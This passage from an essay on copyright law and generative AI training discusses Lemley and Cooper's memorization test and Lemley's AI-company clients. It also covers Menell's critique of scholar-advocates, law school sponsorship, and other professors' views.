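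Their footnotes make the number less decisive. A continuation with a probability of one in 1,000 may still be by far the most likely if every alternative is much rarer. A user who searches for the most probable text could then get the passage on the first try. Some of the other 999 answers may also be close enough to the original to infringe. A court would therefore need to know how the researchers extracted a passage as well as how often it appeared.

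Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a model is an unlawful copy depends on the state of extraction research. A model could therefore become one without any change to its weights if somebody found an easier way to extract a book from it.

The Munich and London courts disagreed about whether a model can be a copy, but under Lemley and Cooper's test both results could be right. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, won in Munich after song lyrics appeared in ChatGPT's output, and that decision is under appeal. According to the London judgment, Stable Diffusion's weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and any single image has only a limited effect on them. The London court also had different evidence before it, and its case concerned pictures rather than text.

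The test is harder on AI companies than the rule Lemley and Cooper prefer. They would like copyright liability to depend only on a model's output, whatever the model contains, and they suggest that Congress could do this by deleting the word "reproduced" from a definition in the statute. Llama could then retain *Harry Potter* in its weights, and J. K. Rowling would have a claim only if the model output the book's text. Some scholars argue that the law already works this way. Lemley and Cooper sympathize with the policy but think those scholars have misread US law.

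## Industry clients and sponsors, and how other law schools compare

Lemley has practiced law for more than thirty years, mostly while teaching, and many of his clients have been technology companies. He was of counsel at Keker & Van Nest from 2001 to 2009, where his résumé lists Google, Intel, Netflix and the file-sharing service Grokster as clients. He was then a partner at Durie Tangri until 2022. Clients there included "virtually every significant Internet company", among them Amazon, Facebook, Google and Twitter. He has also represented companies in other industries, such as the biotechnology firm Genentech.

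### Clients in the AI lawsuits

Lemley has defended at least three generative AI companies against copyright claims: Stability AI against a group of artists, Meta in *Kadrey* and Anthropic in *Bartz*. He and Cooper disclose this work in a footnote to their 2026 article. All three companies stood to gain if courts accepted the permissive position, so Lemley had a professional interest in an argument he was also making as a scholar.

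From 2023 to 2026 he was counsel at the law firm Lex Lumina. At least one news report called him a partner, but his résumé lists him as counsel, a title that usually comes without a share of the firm's profits. As of July 2026 he had no clients.

Lemley also co-founded Lex Machina, which grew out of a Stanford project and sells data about lawsuits, and he sat on its board from 2009 to 2015. Since 2021 he has been on the advisory board of Clairvolex, which makes AI-based legal technology. These positions are much weaker evidence of a conflict of interest over AI training than his work for Meta and Anthropic.

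### The break with Meta

Lemley dropped Meta as a client in January 2025 and announced it on LinkedIn, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Lawyer Lemley Quits AI Case Citing Zuckerberg ‘Descent’* (2025). Meta had recently said it would end its US fact-checking program, change its hateful conduct rules and close its diversity programs. ABA Journal's *Stanford Law prof fires Meta as client* reported that Lemley accused the company and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of a descent into "toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness". He also deactivated his account on Meta's Threads but kept using Facebook to stay in touch with friends.

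His view of the copyright case did not change. SFGate's *Prominent Bay Area lawyer skewers Mark Zuckerberg, fires Meta as a client* (2025) quoted him saying that Meta was "on the right side" of the dispute and that he hoped it would win. This is fairly good evidence that he believes the permissive position, since he was defending a company he had just insulted and that would no longer pay him. He may still have had a financial interest in the outcome, because he stayed at Lex Lumina into 2026 and a victory for Meta would also help other AI companies he has represented.

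Michael Frisch, the ethics counsel at Georgetown's law school, saw no problem with Lemley's withdrawal as Meta's lawyer, but thought that publicly criticizing a client could raise ethics concerns. Those concerns are about Lemley's duties to Meta and have no bearing on whether readers can trust his articles.

The timing affects how much credit Lemley deserves for the memorization research. The study that found long passages of *Harry Potter* in one of Meta's models came out later in 2025, after he had dropped Meta as a client, so he was not publishing results that hurt a current client. The study also covered only models that anyone can download, which excluded Anthropic's Claude.

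### Menell's case against scholars as advocates

Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, has known Lemley for about three decades. The two helped write an intellectual property casebook that first came out in 1997 and is now in its seventeenth edition. In *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship*, Menell (2025) argues that many copyright scholars have become advocates and that judges trust them less as a result.

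Menell distinguishes interpreting the law as it stands from arguing for what it should be. Judges need scholars' help mainly with interpretation, and that help must be honest about the authorities on both sides. Menell thinks scholars who want to win a case are tempted to present their policy preferences as existing law and to leave out contrary evidence. He connects this with the growth of professors' amicus briefs. Before 1990, only one law professor had filed such a brief in a Supreme Court copyright case. Since then, law professors have filed more than seventy, with over 1,000 signatories.

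Menell criticizes Lemley by name, but over file sharing. In 2004 Lemley and Anthony Reese published an article arguing that the law should shield file-sharing services from liability and let copyright owners pursue the people who used them. Lemley was representing Grokster at the time, in a case on its way to the Supreme Court. Grokster's side later suggested similarly in its brief to the Court that the record companies should go after illegal file sharing directly. Reese was of counsel at a firm that represented another of the services. Writing in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts (2025), Menell objects that Lemley and Reese overlooked a basic principle of the economics of law, which puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That might well have been the services.

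Lemley and Reese had disclosed the conflict and written that their opinions were their own. Menell thought this did little to help, because he saw the article as using academic standing to support a client. The omission he describes is serious because the missing argument was bad for Grokster. But Lemley and Reese also had a reason for their proposal that did not depend on who their clients were. They thought suing the services would discourage new technology.

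Menell's evidence that judges have lost trust in scholars is weaker. He shows that courts have often rejected the positions most copyright professors favor, but a judge can reject an argument without doubting the honesty of the person making it. *Sega v. Accolade* is a counterexample from his own career. The appeals court adopted the approach proposed in a professors' brief that he, Pamela Samuelson and Dennis Karjala worked on together. Menell therefore helped create a precedent that AI companies now use.

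Menell has also worked for paying clients. He was an expert witness for Lucasfilm and for the tax authorities in a case against Microsoft, and a consultant to Marvin Gaye's family in a music copyright case. He has acted as counsel for a private client only once, for a software developer in a dispute with Electronic Arts, and has since come to believe that law professors should not take that role. An expert witness has a duty to the court that an advocate lacks, but Menell defends his work for the developer on the grounds that it matched his scholarly views, and Lemley could say the same about his work for Meta.

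### Three replies

"Fair Learning" came out in 2021, before the lawsuits over generative AI, so Anthropic and Stability AI can't have influenced it. But Lemley was then a partner at a firm whose clients included Google and Facebook, and both companies had a large stake in machine learning. A lawyer writing to please those two companies, though, would probably have left out the article's warning that strict copyright rules would favor them.

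In 1995, a year after he became an assistant professor, Lemley joined a panel of academic advisers to the American Committee for Interoperable Systems. Menell describes the committee as a consortium of more than twenty hardware and software companies that lobbied on intellectual property and filed amicus briefs. Lemley has had ties to the technology industry for nearly as long as he has been a full-time academic, so his early career doesn't settle whether his views or his clients came first.

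The second reply is that practicing law improves scholarship. Lemley has litigated more than 100 cases, which should help him predict what courts will do, and such predictions are a large part of his 2026 article with Cooper. But a lawyer who mostly defends technology companies encounters their evidence and worries more often than those of novelists. Confidentiality also limits the benefit. Lemley and Cooper state that their article reflects no confidential information from any company, so it could not include whatever he learned from Meta or Anthropic about how they train models.

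The third is that disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. Lemley has taken an interest in this problem and co-wrote a 2016 open letter on ethical norms in intellectual property scholarship.

The disclosure in his 2026 article with Cooper is fairly full. It names the three AI cases and states that the work does not reflect the views of any company, though the word "including" before the case names leaves open whether there were others. Readers can use the disclosure to decide which passages to check, most obviously the footnote that dismisses market dilution, the theory that most threatens his former clients.

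Disclosure is less useful once other people start citing an article. The professors who supported Meta in *Kadrey* cited "Fair Learning", although one of its authors had been Meta's lawyer in the same case. Judge Chhabria was in a position to know about that connection, but a judge who sees the article cited in a brief ten years from now may not be.

### LST's sponsors

Law firms pay $32,500 a year, or $75,000 for three years, to be industry affiliates of LST. Companies pay the full $100,000 a year. Stanford Law School says that the fees support research and education, and that the agreements come up for renewal at the end of each calendar year. A company that dislikes LST's work could therefore leave fairly quickly.

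In return, affiliates can:

- nominate speakers and suggest subjects for events, including a patent law institute that Stanford runs with Berkeley
- nominate two people to attend these events
- take part in annual advisory board and planning meetings, where they can give input on research and programs
- receive LST's publications and have their names appear in its printed and online materials

None of these benefits gives sponsors the right to see or approve research before publication. Sponsorship is more likely to influence which topics LST pays attention to. An AI company could suggest a panel on how licensing costs hurt startups, and its representatives would meet LST's faculty at the planning meetings. A publisher or film studio could join on the same terms, but few novelists could afford the fee. The conflict would be most direct if a sponsor were currently being sued over AI training.

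The school lists six faculty and staff as participants in the affiliate program, and Lemley is not among them. As LST's director, he may still benefit from the fees, but the program's description gives no reason to treat them as payments to him.

An older gift to another Stanford center shows how an institutional tie can go undisclosed. In 2007 Lawrence Lessig, who had founded Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, published an opinion piece in the *New York Times* defending the legality of YouTube, which Google owned. Google had given the center $2 million several months earlier, equal to twenty years of LST's fee for companies, and Lessig did not mention it. Menell recounts the episode and includes Lessig's reply that the money had not directly benefited him and that he had played no part in raising it. The gift went to the center and had nothing to do with AI, so it is not evidence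 against LST's present faculty. But a disclosure that covers only a scholar's clients, like the one in Lemley and Cooper's article, would not have included such a gift.

### Berkeley, Columbia and Harvard

Berkeley's Center for Law & Technology has also relied on outside money. In 1998 a new dean told its directors that the center would have to pay for itself. Menell visited law firms, and about thirty agreed to give between $10,000 and $25,000 a year in unrestricted funds. The firms had a practical reason to give, because they were paying headhunters $30,000 for each young lawyer recruited from the East Coast and the center was training students nearby. At one of these meetings a partner suggested an of counsel position for Menell, which he declined.

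Columbia's Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts has closer ties to critics of the permissive position. Menell thanked the center and Jane Ginsburg, one of those critics, for the chance to give the lecture his article is based on.

Harvard's Rebecca Tushnet has repeatedly represented other scholars in copyright cases. Her *Brief of Copyright Scholars as Amici Curiae in Support of the Petitioner* (2020) supported Google in its software dispute with Oracle, and she was one of the lawyers for the professors who backed Meta.

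| Program | Funding terms | Disclosed client work | Leading scholar's view on training | Filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LST, Stanford | $100,000 a year for companies; $32,500 for law firms | Lemley: Stability AI, Meta, Anthropic | Lemley: should generally be lawful | Lemley for the publisher's side in *Emmerich*; Juelsgaard clinic for ROSS's side |
| Center for Law & Technology, Berkeley | $10,000 to $25,000 a year from each law firm (late 1990s) | Menell: Lucasfilm, the Gaye family and others | Samuelson: resembles Google Books | *Grokster*: Menell for the copyright owners' side, Samuelson for Grokster's |
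| Kernochan Center, Columbia | | | Ginsburg: unlike human learning | John Kernochan: brief for an arts group in a 1989 Supreme Court case |
| Harvard Law School | $5.4 million gift for a professorship and its internet center (1998) | | Tushnet: often fair, depending on the output | Tushnet for scholars supporting Google and Meta |

A center with an empty cell may still have sponsors, and its scholars may still have clients. The funding figures are hard to compare because Berkeley's are more than two decades older than Stanford's, and Harvard's figure covers a single gift.

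Views on training are easier to compare. In Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?*, Tushnet says most generative AI is probably not good for society, but copyright is the wrong way to regulate it. She rejects market dilution for much the same reason as Lemley. She points out that record players put restaurant musicians out of work, and nobody thought this made record players unfair. She also expects license fees to go mainly to large copyright owners, because artists lack the bargaining power to claim a share.

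Samuelson reaches a similar conclusion about training, but for different reasons. In a University of Colorado talk included in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), she compares training to the Google Books case because the developer analyzes relationships among words and images rather than offering the works for people to read or watch. She finds the idea of letting developers train on everything in return for paying into a collective license attractive, but asks whether it could work. A court refused to approve a similar arrangement for Google Books, and the Copyright Office later dropped its own proposal after negative responses.

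Tushnet's position is the best evidence that the permissive view does not depend on liking AI companies or wanting them to prosper. It is weaker evidence that scholars without AI clients agree with Lemley, because she could have clients that the magazine interview doesn't mention. These scholars are also not independent of him. Lemley has written articles with both Tushnet and Samuelson, and he and Cooper thank Tushnet for conversations about their 2026 paper. Samuelson chairs the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, where Lemley has been an adviser since 2004. According to Menell, the foundation has taken money from large technology companies.

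Scholars elsewhere are divided too. Matthew Sag of Emory supported Meta, while Robert Brauneis of George Washington University doubts that training is fair use. A reader could therefore find a respected professor on either side who has not worked for an AI company, but would have to check each professor's clients to be sure.

Berkeley's faculty have disagreed for decades. When the dean demanded that the center support itself, Menell, Robert Merges and Lemley, who was then at Berkeley, wanted to keep it going. Samuelson preferred to dismantle it and was planning a public policy clinic that she and her husband would fund. In *Grokster*, she filed a brief supporting the file-sharing services, which sixty law professors signed, and Menell filed one for the other side. Karjala told Menell that he found Menell's brief persuasive, but he also signed Samuelson's because, he said, he "hated" Hollywood.

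That dispute doesn't show how Menell would rule on AI training. Samuelson thinks AI training differs from file sharing in an important way, because file sharing gave people whole songs to listen to, while AI developers copy works to analyze them. Menell could accept that distinction and still believe Grokster deserved to lose.
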